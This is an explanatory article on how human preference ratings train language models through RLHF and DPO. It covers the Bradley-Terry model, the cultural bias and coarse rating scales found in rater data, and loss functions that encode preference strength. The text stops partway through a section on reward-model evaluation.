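# Coarse rating scales and cultural bias in human feedback for language models

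## How does a human rating become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of the models' responses. A language model is first trained to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The resulting base model can continue a document in many styles, but it does not reliably answer questions well. Nobody has a formula that a computer could use to judge whether advice, an explanation or a poem is good, so RLHF uses human choices instead. Raters, whom a developer pays or asks to judge the model's responses, say which response is better. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices and give any response a single number, the reward. The developer then trains the language model to produce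 responses that earn a high reward.

A rater often reads several paragraphs and responds with one choice or one number, so most of what the rater noticed goes unrecorded. Raters' judgments also reflect the manners and values of the places they come from, and the rating doesn't separate these from the quality of the response. How much each problem affects the finished model depends on how the ratings are processed and used in training.

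### From a prompt to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the process in three steps that later accounts of RLHF repeat. The paper covers OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which were forerunners of ChatGPT. OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts, and trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.

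Next, raters compare responses from the fine-tuned model. Suppose a user asks how to tell a manager that her plan contains a mistake, and the model writes two responses. Response A advises pointing out the mistake plainly at the next team meeting, and response B advises raising it in private, as a question. A rater picks A. The training record contains the prompt, both responses and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it.

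OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time because this produces comparisons faster. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Most of the prompts came from customers, so the contractors had to infer what those customers wanted. During training, the researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user when it conflicted with other aims, but in the final evaluation they asked the contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. The same contractor could therefore judge the same pair differently at each stage.

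To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed the last layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the model to output one number for a prompt and its response. Training on each comparison raises the number for the preferred response relative to the other.

Raters take no part in the last step. The language model writes responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If the reward model has learned to associate the choice of A with plain speaking, it can reward plain speaking in answers on subjects that no rater saw. A penalty limits how far the language model changes, growing as its word probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023),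 in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on texts like the ones it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may settle on a few high-scoring answers. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the cycle.

The effect is large enough that the contractors preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. Over 96% of their data was in English.

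### The Bradley-Terry model

The step from choices to numbers rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the rewards of the two responses. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. When the rewards are equal, their difference is zero and the probability is one half. The probability approaches 1 as A's reward rises further above B's. Solving the formula for the reward difference gives the logarithm of the odds: r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)).

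Suppose 75% of raters prefer the plain-spoken response A. The odds are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1, so the fitted difference is ln 3, about 1.10. A 60% majority would give 0.41, and a 90% majority would give 2.20.

Training finds this value by minimizing a penalty, or loss, which for each comparison equals −ln sigmoid(r_preferred − r_other). With the 75–25 split, a reward difference of 0 gives an average loss of 0.69. A difference of 3 gives 0.80, because the model then predicts near-unanimous agreement while a quarter of the raters disagree. The average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the difference is 1.10. Developers don't need a hundred votes on every pair, because the reward model combines information from many similar pairs.

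The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 1.10 and 0 fit the raters' choices exactly as well as rewards of 101.10 and 100. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that if two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same preferences and lead to the same best language model in the reinforcement learning step. The zero point is a convention, and OpenAI set it so that the contractors' own example answers scored zero on average. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether both pieces of advice about the manager were good or both were poor. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise notes that the chosen answer is better than the alternative shown, but both may be wrong.

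The size of the difference reflects how predictably raters choose A and doesn't directly measure how much better they think A is. If 75% of raters prefer A, the fitted difference is 1.10, whether those raters find A slightly better or far better. Some developers ask raters how strong their preference is, but *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) observes that current training methods largely ignore the answer.

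A single number per response also cannot represent circular preferences, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, lists these among the ways real preferences break the assumptions behind a single reward. Preferences also drift while raters work and shift with how a question is framed.

### Direct preference optimization

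Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It uses a known solution to the reinforcement learning step, in which the best language model's probability for each response is the starting model's probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the response's reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for the response to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so that term cancels. The loss can then be computed from the two models' probabilities, and training raises the relative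 probability of the preferred response.

Under the same solution, a modest majority of raters can change a model greatly when β is small. If 75% of raters prefer A and β is 1, the ideal trained model multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by 3. If β is 0.1, it multiplies them by 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000. RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model has the same ideal solution, so DPO changes the computation but not the content of the raters' choices.

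### Random error, disagreement and bias

A 75 to 25 split in favour of A gives a fitted reward difference of 1.10 whether it comes from random error, real disagreement or bias. With random error, for example, every rater would prefer A after a careful reading, but raters skim and tire, and each picks B one time in four. With real disagreement, three quarters of the raters might think it courteous to speak plainly to a manager while a quarter think it rude, and each would give the same answer every time. A bias moves many judgments the same way for a reason unrelated to what the developer wants to measure. For example, raters might favour A because it is longer, when they would have divided evenly between texts of equal length.

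Adding raters reduces random error, because individual slips average out and the better response wins the vote more reliably. If raters disagree about which response is better, adding more of them only measures the split more precisely. If they share a bias, adding more makes the wrong answer look more certain.

The usual check on data quality, the rate at which raters agree with each other, does not distinguish rater error from sincere disagreement. Two raters picked at random will agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) if each rater errs one time in four, but also if nobody errs and a quarter of the raters sincerely prefer B. Asking each rater the same question twice would separate the two cases, because error-prone raters would repeat their first choice only 62.5% of the time, while sincere raters would always repeat it. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and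 it is impossible to tell from that figure alone how much of their disagreement was error and how much was sincere.

Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and used the models to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for raters whose judgments were in the training data. The small drop suggests that the reward models had not merely learned the quirks of individual raters. But all five groups came from one hiring process, so the test could not detect a taste shared by the whole pool.

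In a mixed pool of raters, cultural difference shows up as disagreement. If nearly all the raters come from plain-speaking workplaces, though, 95% might choose A, and the high agreement would make the data look clean. The bias becomes visible only when the ratings are compared with an outside standard, such as the judgments of the people who will use the model.

### What stands in for culture

Culture here means the habits, values and manners that members of a group learn from one another. Researchers can't determine it from a rater's profile, so they record something simpler and treat it as a substitute.

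Country is the most common way to group raters, partly because international surveys of values report their results by country. Grouping by country hides differences between regions, religions, classes and generations, and it puts recent immigrants with people whose families have lived there for centuries. People who do online rating work are also seldom representative of their country.

Languages do not follow national borders. Spanish is spoken in Madrid, Mexico City and Lima, while India has many languages. English is especially difficult because many people who work in it did not grow up with it. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), follows a worker called Katya who assessed chatbot conversations, partly on whether the tone was suitable. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. A dataset that recorded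 only the language would label those conversations as English and omit what the users considered polite and where the rater had learned to judge politeness.

Dialect is a finer category than language and can reveal unequal treatment within one country, for instance of speakers of African American English. However, studies of dialect usually vary the wording of a text, so they test how a model responds to a way of writing, not what its speakers value. Many speakers also change their dialect depending on who they are with.

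Demographic groups, such as those defined by age, gender, ethnicity or religion, describe the rater rather than the text. Categories made for one country often fit poorly in another. The racial categories of the United States census, for example, mean little in Indonesia. A group average is also a weak guide to any one member. These substitutes for culture overlap with other factors, so a gap between raters in two countries may reflect schooling, pay or fluency in the task's language as much as culture.

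### Human feedback in 2026

Human choices are now one of several sources of reward. Where a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or a program that must pass tests, developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert describes preferences as what remains for questions without a right answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for assessing quality, names comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for that kind of work. Rubrics are written lists of criteria that a response should meet.

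AI judges, language models that grade other models' responses, often apply the rubrics, but their scores can still depend on human choices. For example, *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a judge that scores each response separately against a rubric. It uses comparisons to train the judge so that its scores rank the responses in the same order as people did.

The paid work has shifted accordingly. 凤凰网 describes hundreds of people on one project writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes an answer ideal. Mercor, which recruited them, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. But some workers still make plain comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection"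 first among its crowd workers' tasks.

The leading developers publish very little about these judgments. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, mentions "human-preference data" in a single phrase and omits the number of raters, their countries and their instructions. European Union law requires such summaries, and enforcement began in August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from AIAL, a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, assessed 80 of them and found vague and incomplete information. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic under a Californian law were similarly general.

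Models whose weights anyone can download are only somewhat better documented. Lambert writes that as of 2026 none comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent public collections. The mix of human and AI judgments used to train the newest models is also unknown. Outside researchers therefore study cultural bias mainly through public datasets, downloadable reward models, and the behaviour of finished chatbots.

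## What does a single rating of a long answer leave out?

A rater comparing two long answers about the manager's mistaken plan may notice a strong opening, a false claim in the third paragraph and a tone that would be received badly at work. The rating form doesn't let the rater record most of this, and the rater may also have missed something important.

### The scales in use

In the simplest form of feedback, people choose the better of two responses. Experts in seven fields did this for Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, let 23,404 participants choose between two chatbots or declare a tie. With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, people rate one response at a time. Lambert's example is a public demonstration site run by the Allen Institute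 for AI.

Developers who collect judgments for training have usually asked for more detail. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers rated each comparison on an eight-step scale with no option for a tie. Meta's raters picked the response they preferred and then chose one of four preference strengths. The weakest was "negligibly better or unsure" in *Llama 2* (2023) and "marginally better" in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

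Some projects used ratings, alone or alongside comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published graded comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to go with 1-to-5 ratings of the same responses. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small scoring model on 1-to-5 ratings in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. PRISM, a public dataset, has the finest scale. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

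The table gives the maximum information, in bits, that one answer on each scale can carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Projects from before 2025 have the label "history" because the leading developers rarely disclose what they use now.

| What the rater gives | Source | Year | Possible answers | Most bits | What became of the answer |
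|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better of two responses | Xu and colleagues | 2023 (history) | 2 | 1.0 | Evaluation only |
| Thumbs up or down | Lambert | 2026 | 2 | 1.0 | Some algorithms can train on it directly |
| The better of two chatbots, or a tie | Petrova and colleagues | 2026 | 3 | 1.6 | Evaluation only |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Li and colleagues | 2025 | 5 | 2.3 | Rescaled to a reward between 0 and 1 |
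| Rating from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities | Wang and colleagues | 2024 (history) | 5 per quality | 2.3 per quality | Reward models learned to predict the ratings |
| Overall quality from 1 to 7 | Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 (history) | 7 | 2.8 | Kept as extra data; the reward model learned from rankings |
| Comparison with six graded answers, or "neither response is valid" | Wang and colleagues | 2024 (history) | 7 | 2.8 | Averaged over three raters, then used with and without the strength |
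| Eight-step comparison | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 (history) | 8 | 3.0 | Direction only; weakest preferences dropped |
| Choice plus one of four strengths | *Llama 2* | 2023 (history) | 8 | 3.0 | Direction, with the strength as a target gap between rewards |
| Choice plus one of four strengths | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 2024 (history) | 8 | 3.0 | Direction only; two weakest strengths dropped |
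| Slider, stored as 1 to 100 | Kirk and colleagues | 2024 (history) | 100 | 6.6 | Public research data |

Much of the detail in raters' graded judgments never reached a reward model. Anthropic discarded comparisons where the rater expressed the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so "slightly better" and "far better" counted the same. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) reviewed major published RLHF projects in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* and found scales of 3 to 19 points, which developers typically reduced to two or three levels before training.

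Near-ties become more common as models improve. Meta collected over a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. Over those weeks, the share of pairs that raters marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, while "significantly better" became rarer. A developer who keeps only strong preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3, therefore discards a growing share of the comparisons.

### How much one answer can carry

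A rating on a scale with k options carries at most log2(k) bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of k equally likely options. Identifying one of eight options takes three questions, because each question halves the number of remaining options.

Real ratings seldom carry this much information. If 90% of responses get a thumbs up, most clicks are predictable and the average click carries only 0.47 bits. Mistakes also reduce the information. If either of two answers is equally likely to be the better one, a tired rater who picks correctly three times out of four provides 0.19 bits about which is better.

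Ranking many responses at once provides less than one bit of information per pair. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking without ties carries up to 18.5 bits, or about two bits per response. The 36 pairs that OpenAI extracted from such a ranking carry fewer than 36 bits because a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C.

PRISM's slider can record at most 6.6 bits, and only if the rater can tell 62 from 63. If raters can place a response only within a ten-point band, they have about ten distinguishable positions, or 3.3 bits. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse, and because it shows how strongly someone prefers a response. They acknowledge that it takes more mental effort, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's. They also told the models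 to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly to limit participants' fatigue, so the finest scale in the table was used to rate very short texts.

Longer texts contain far more to judge. Responses in the datasets Li and colleagues used average 185 words. If a response of that length has ten sentences, marking each one true or false could take ten bits, more than any single answer in the table can convey.

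Wang and colleagues had both ratings and comparisons for the same responses, so they could observe directly what a single rating leaves out. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which means they saw a difference that the 5-point scale was too coarse to record.

A coarse scale can also hide how divided people are. Kagrecha and colleagues give the example of two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each get 60% approval on a yes-or-no question. On a finer scale, the answers on abortion might cluster at the extremes and those on traffic near the middle.

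### Unlike qualities in one number

Suppose a rater scores accuracy, clarity, completeness and tone from 1 to 5. A polished response with serious errors might get 2, 5, 5 and 4, which averages 4. A response that is solid throughout, with a 4 on every criterion, has the same average. There are 35 ways to assign the four scores that average 4, and someone who sees only the average can't tell them apart.

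When a form asks only for overall quality, the rater also decides how much each trait counts, and nobody records those weights. One rater might give the plain-spoken advice about the manager a 3 because it seems clear but rude, while another might give it a 3 because it seems courteous but incomplete.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used a regression to estimate how much different errors lowered a text's overall rating. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered them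 much less. Harmful content and poor grammar showed no effect, but they were so rare in these texts that the study could hardly have detected one.

Experts also differ in how much weight they give each quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had specialists rank long research reports written by AI systems and separately judge each report's relevance, coverage and citations. One specialist's rankings mostly followed their own judgments of relevance and coverage, while another put much more weight on whether every claim had a citation that supported it.

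Which model looks best can depend on the quality being judged. When Petrova and colleagues compared 28 models, Grok 3 came second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came second for how smoothly it interacted and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. Participants declared a tie in only 10% of comparisons when asked for the overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. In most comparisons, they evidently chose a winner without seeing any difference in safety, so the overall vote contains little information about it. The models may have been equally safe, or ordinary conversations may seldom test safety.

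### Credit for the whole text

A rating doesn't show which sentence led the rater to give it. The reward model likewise gives one number for the entire response, and the reinforcement learning algorithm has to determine from that number which words to make more likely.

Li and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that a 1 became 0, a 4 became 0.75 and a 5 became 1, and trained their scoring model to predict these values. Their algorithm generates four responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the average of the four. Suppose the rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the best response gets an advantage of (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.18, or about 1.4. That advantage applies to the whole response, so if its third sentence is false, training makes that sentence more likely along with the good ones.

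OpenAI's algorithm for InstructGPT also estimates how well a response is going while the model is still writing it, which can give some parts of the response more credit than others. But that estimate starts out as a copy of the reward model, which learned only from judgments of whole responses.

With enough examples, training can still separate good sentences from bad ones. If false statements lower ratings on average, responses that contain them will receive less reward on average, and the model will gradually produce fewer. This takes a lot of data when answers are long. If ten sentences affect a rating equally and independently, each accounts for only a tenth of the variation, and the other nine act as noise. Averaging also can't separate two features that nearly always occur together. If accurate answers in the training data are usually confident as well, it is impossible to tell from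 the ratings alone whether raters were rewarding accuracy or confidence. Some researchers therefore collect judgments of separate passages.

### What raters miss in long responses

All of this assumes that the rater noticed what was good and bad in the text. Hosking and colleagues tested that assumption in a second experiment with 1,500 texts. They told language models to write most of the texts in one of four styles (assertive, cautious, simple or complex) and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. They then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

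Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of texts written without instructions about style, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. For assertive texts, the crowdworkers' rate fell to 2.2% and the researchers' rose to 24.6%. The gap was much smaller for cautious texts, where crowdworkers marked errors in 7.1% and the researchers in 12.5%. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their judgments aren't a neutral standard, but modest differences in strictness can't explain such a wide gap for assertive texts. Assertive texts also received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), although better texts may simply sound more assertive.

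The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned £0.60 for marking the errors in a pair of texts. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. They were still careful enough that when the researchers slipped in a response to a different prompt, they rated it below its partner more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though neither fault depends on the prompt. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of specific faults.

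Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking. It told them that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, even though they could have found the error with one click.

Experts take longer and look for different things. In the study by Xu and colleagues, experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair of answers and explained their choices in writing. The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by crowdworkers on WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and completeness 12 times, while crowdworkers mentioned them 20 and 6 times. Crowdworkers more often cited conciseness and specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. The two groups cited ease of understanding equally often. However, they judged different questions, and the experts' explanations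 were about three times as long, which gave experts more room to mention accuracy.

Length can raise or lower ratings, so it's risky to assume that raters always favour longer answers. WebGPT's crowdworkers liked short, direct answers even when they might be incomplete, while the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues preferred longer texts until they became repetitive.

Research reports written by today's AI systems take even more reading. Hwang and colleagues hired five specialists, who needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports. Pairs of specialists agreed 55% of the time when a tie against a preference counted as a disagreement. Several of the systems produced reports of similar quality, and agreement was substantially higher for three systems that differed clearly.

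Four of the specialists judged reports on questions in or near their field, and all five judged reports on questions they had written themselves, ideally about their own research. An AI judge's overall scores matched the specialists' preferences in 65% of pairs for questions near their field, but only 57% for their own questions. The researchers then showed the specialists passages where they and the AI judge disagreed about relevance. The specialists more often deferred to the AI judge on questions near their field, and more often called the matter subjective on their own questions. These results come from only 60 and 75 pairs of reports, but they suggest that raters with general knowledge of a field miss or discount things that matter to a specialist.

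### The case for coarse scales

Developers have good reasons to use simple questions. Comparing two answers doesn't require raters to define quality or remember what they meant by a 4 yesterday. Comparisons are also cheap, so developers can cover many more prompts. Anthropic hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more careful checks.

Raters also agree more easily on a coarse scale, partly because two people who answer "slightly better" and "much better" disagree about the strength of the preference but agree about its direction. Wang and colleagues found only moderate agreement on their graded comparisons, 0.49 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They raised it to 0.88 by using the three most similar judgments for each pair, then dropping pairs on which raters remained far apart or had no clear average preference.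 This made the data cleaner, but some of the discarded disagreement may have been sincere.

However, a simple question doesn't guarantee agreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early experiment in this kind of training. The researchers and their hired raters made the same choice only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% for guessing. Many of the texts were very similar.

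Collecting many votes can make up for much of this noise. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website that had collected about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, roughly 8,000 for each model. If a model wins half of 8,000 independent votes, the margin of error is about one percentage point. Averaging also helped in Hwang and colleagues' study, where the correlation between an AI judge's scores and the specialists' preferences was 0.40 for the average results of whole systems but 0.25 for individual reports. They concluded that overall preferences are useful for ranking systems but poorly suited to assessing a single report. RLHF rewards single responses, so it depends on the reward model to combine what it has learned from many similar ones.

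Many yes-or-no choices can together produce a fine scale. If a response is slightly better than its rival, perhaps 55% of raters will choose it, and if it is much better, perhaps 95% will. This works because raters differ. If every rater always spotted the better response, it would get 100% of the votes in both cases, and the votes would not show whether its advantage was small or large.

Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 for each expert judgment. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.30 for overall scores on a pair of texts, so one expert judgment costs about as much as nine crowdworkers' opinions. If each crowdworker independently errs one time in four, a majority vote of three will be right 84% of the time, and a majority vote of nine will be right 95% of the time. The benefit of adding raters depends on their making mistakes independently.

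Those nine opinions help much less when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose raters compare a confident but false response with a hesitant but true one, and only one rater in ten spots the error while the others choose the confident response. A single rater then picks the true response 10% of the time, but a majority of nine does so less than 0.1% of the time. The crowdworkers did about this poorly on assertive texts. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught only about one in eleven, and this was after the researchers had combined several people's answers on each text.

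Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this problem either, because even a thousand overall scores don't show how much of the result came from accuracy and how much from tone. Nine crowdworkers may be good value for finding out whether an explanation is easy to follow, but they are a poor substitute for an expert in judging whether it is true.

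## Do finer rating scales give a better reward signal?

Kagrecha and colleagues found that developers who collect graded judgments typically reduce them to two or three levels before training. If the discarded detail is useful, developers could train a better reward model on judgments they already pay for. If it is mostly noise, asking raters only which of two responses is better would work as well.

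### Estimating a group's opinion from a few raters

Kagrecha and colleagues studied how many raters it takes to estimate the opinions of a larger group. They had a language model write 1,020 questions on social attitudes, such as how comfortable people feel discussing politics with relatives of other generations at holiday gatherings. Thirty-nine crowdworkers from Thailand answered Thai translations of all the questions on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5.

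The researchers randomly split the crowdworkers into 20 input raters and 19 others whose answers they tried to predict. They compared two prediction methods. The first averaged the answers of a few input raters and mixed the result with the typical pattern over all questions, so that two or three unusual answers wouldn't dominate. The second was a small neural network that learned from other questions how the input raters' answers relate to those of the 19.

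The network matched averaging with about 54% fewer raters on 11-point data and about 44% fewer on 5-point data. Where averaging used 18 raters, the network needed 10 on 5-point data and 17 on binary data.

The difference arises because averaging discards much of the information in a graded answer. It estimates the share of people who would answer 0 or below by counting the raters who did, so −1 and −5 count the same. The network can use the distinction between them, which binary answers don't record. If a usually mild rater answers −5, other people's answers are probably low too, but the same answer from a habitually harsh rater is weaker evidence of that.

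These percentages compare two methods on the same scale. They don't mean that a 5-point question needs 44% fewer raters than a yes-or-no question, because the 5-point task also requires a more detailed prediction.

Training a reward model only on which response each rater preferred is a similar kind of averaging. Kagrecha and colleagues therefore also scored both methods on estimating the share of people whose answers fall on the positive side of the scale, which is closer to what RLHF needs. The network's advantage shrank on this measure, where it needed 29% fewer raters with 5-point data and 36% fewer with 11-point data.

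Training the network also requires extra judgments. In the researchers' example, a developer wants judgments on 10,000 items and would normally collect 20 for each, or 200,000 in total. With the network, 14 per item would be enough, but 20 additional people would have to judge each of 1,000 of the items for training. The total would be 160,000, or 20% fewer.

It is uncertain how much of this saving would carry over to language models. The items were short survey questions, not model responses, and the researchers didn't train a reward model. All 39 people answered every question, so the network could learn each person's habits, but in a large rating project each rater sees only a small share of the responses. Kagrecha and colleagues also doubt that the advantage would keep growing as scales get finer, since people given a 100-point scale might answer only in steps of five or ten.

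### Putting preference strength into the loss

Raters usually compare two model responses, so a developer has to decide how "slightly better" and "much better" should affect the rewards. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is −ln sigmoid(g), where g is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, and it ignores the strength of the preference. Developers have modified this loss in three main ways.

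Meta's Llama 2 team used a margin loss:

−ln sigmoid(g − m)

Here m is larger for stronger preferences. In one version, Meta set it to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest rating. When the rewards differ by m, the loss is the same as the ordinary formula gives for equal rewards, so training pushes the rewards further apart when the preference is strong.

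Wang and colleagues moved m outside the logarithm and called the result a scaled loss:

−m ln sigmoid(g)

The weight m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength of the preference, so a strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. This has the same effect as including each pair with a strong preference three times in the training data.

A soft-label loss, which Apple used for its language models, turns the grade into a probability p:

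−p ln sigmoid(g) − (1 − p) ln sigmoid(−g)

For example, p might be 0.95 for the strongest preference, then 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for weaker ones. This loss is lowest when g equals ln(p / (1 − p)), so each grade has a target value of g, such as 2.94 for the strongest preference and 1.10 for "slightly better" (p = 0.75). The margin and scaled losses have no such target because, for a single pair, both keep falling as g grows. Even a "slightly better" judgment therefore pushes the rewards apart without limit unless other judgments pull them back. But the soft label treats "slightly better" as if a quarter of raters would have chosen the other response, and how strongly one person prefers a response may not match the share of people who agree.

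Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these losses comes from a model of how people choose a grade. Developers pick the values of m or p by hand, and have to pick them again whenever the number or wording of the answer levels changes.

### A model of how raters choose a grade

As an alternative, Afsharrad and colleagues propose the ordered-logit model, which statisticians have long used for survey answers that have a natural order. In this model, a rater perceives the reward difference between A and B with some random error. Fixed thresholds divide the range of perceived differences into intervals, one for each answer, and the rater gives the answer whose interval contains the difference they perceive.

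Write s for r_A − r_B, and let the thresholds on A's side be t1, t2 and t3, with matching negative thresholds on B's side. The probabilities are:

- P(A slightly better) = sigmoid(t2 − s) − sigmoid(t1 − s)
- P(A better) = sigmoid(t3 − s) − sigmoid(t2 − s)
- P(A much better) = 1 − sigmoid(t3 − s)
- P(equal) = sigmoid(t1 − s) − sigmoid(−t1 − s)
- P(B better, at any strength) = sigmoid(−t1 − s)

If the reward difference is 1.0 and the thresholds are at plus or minus 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the rater prefers B with a probability of about 0.18 and calls the responses equal with a probability of 0.20. The probabilities that the rater calls A slightly better, better and much better are 0.24, 0.26 and 0.12. With a single threshold at zero, the rater has only two possible answers and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

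Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to minimize the loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's answer. The data thus determine how far apart "slightly better" and "better" should be. But the thresholds are the same for all raters, so the model cannot represent cultural or personal habits of using a scale.

The loss does not always determine how large the rewards should be. If a model already places every training pair in the correct interval, each doubling of all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that no finite solution minimizes the loss in this case. They add a penalty on the squared thresholds, which keeps both the thresholds and the rewards from growing without limit.

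They also tested two variants. One lets the thresholds for A and B differ, in case raters treat the two positions differently. Wang and colleagues found a small asymmetry in HelpSteer2, where raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because they had read the second more recently or because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. The other, the all-threshold loss, adds a penalty for each threshold where the reward difference falls on the wrong side, so larger mistakes get larger penalties.

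The choice of loss matters most when a majority has a mild preference and a minority has a strong one. Suppose three raters find the plain-spoken advice about the manager's mistake, response A, slightly better, while a fourth finds the private question, response B, much better. The table gives the reward difference that best fits these four ratings, using m values of 1 and 3, p values of 0.75 and 0.95, and the thresholds from the example above.

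| Loss | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|
| Direction only | 1.10 |
| Margin | 1.71 |
| Scaled | 0 |
| Soft label | 0.30 |
| Ordered logit | 0.29 |

Under the scaled loss, one strong vote cancels three mild ones. The margin loss uses the same grades but increases A's lead, because under it no single answer can pull on the difference with a force greater than 1. The dissenting rater is already close to that limit, so the margins mainly add to the pull of the other three. With identical ratings, a developer using the margin loss could therefore train a model that favours plain speaking, while a developer using the scaled loss could train one that is indifferent to it. The scaled loss also gives extra influence to anyone who habitually chooses the strongest answer.

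### What reward models gain from the grades

Wang and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using their ratings and graded comparisons of the same responses. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher reward, averaged over four categories.

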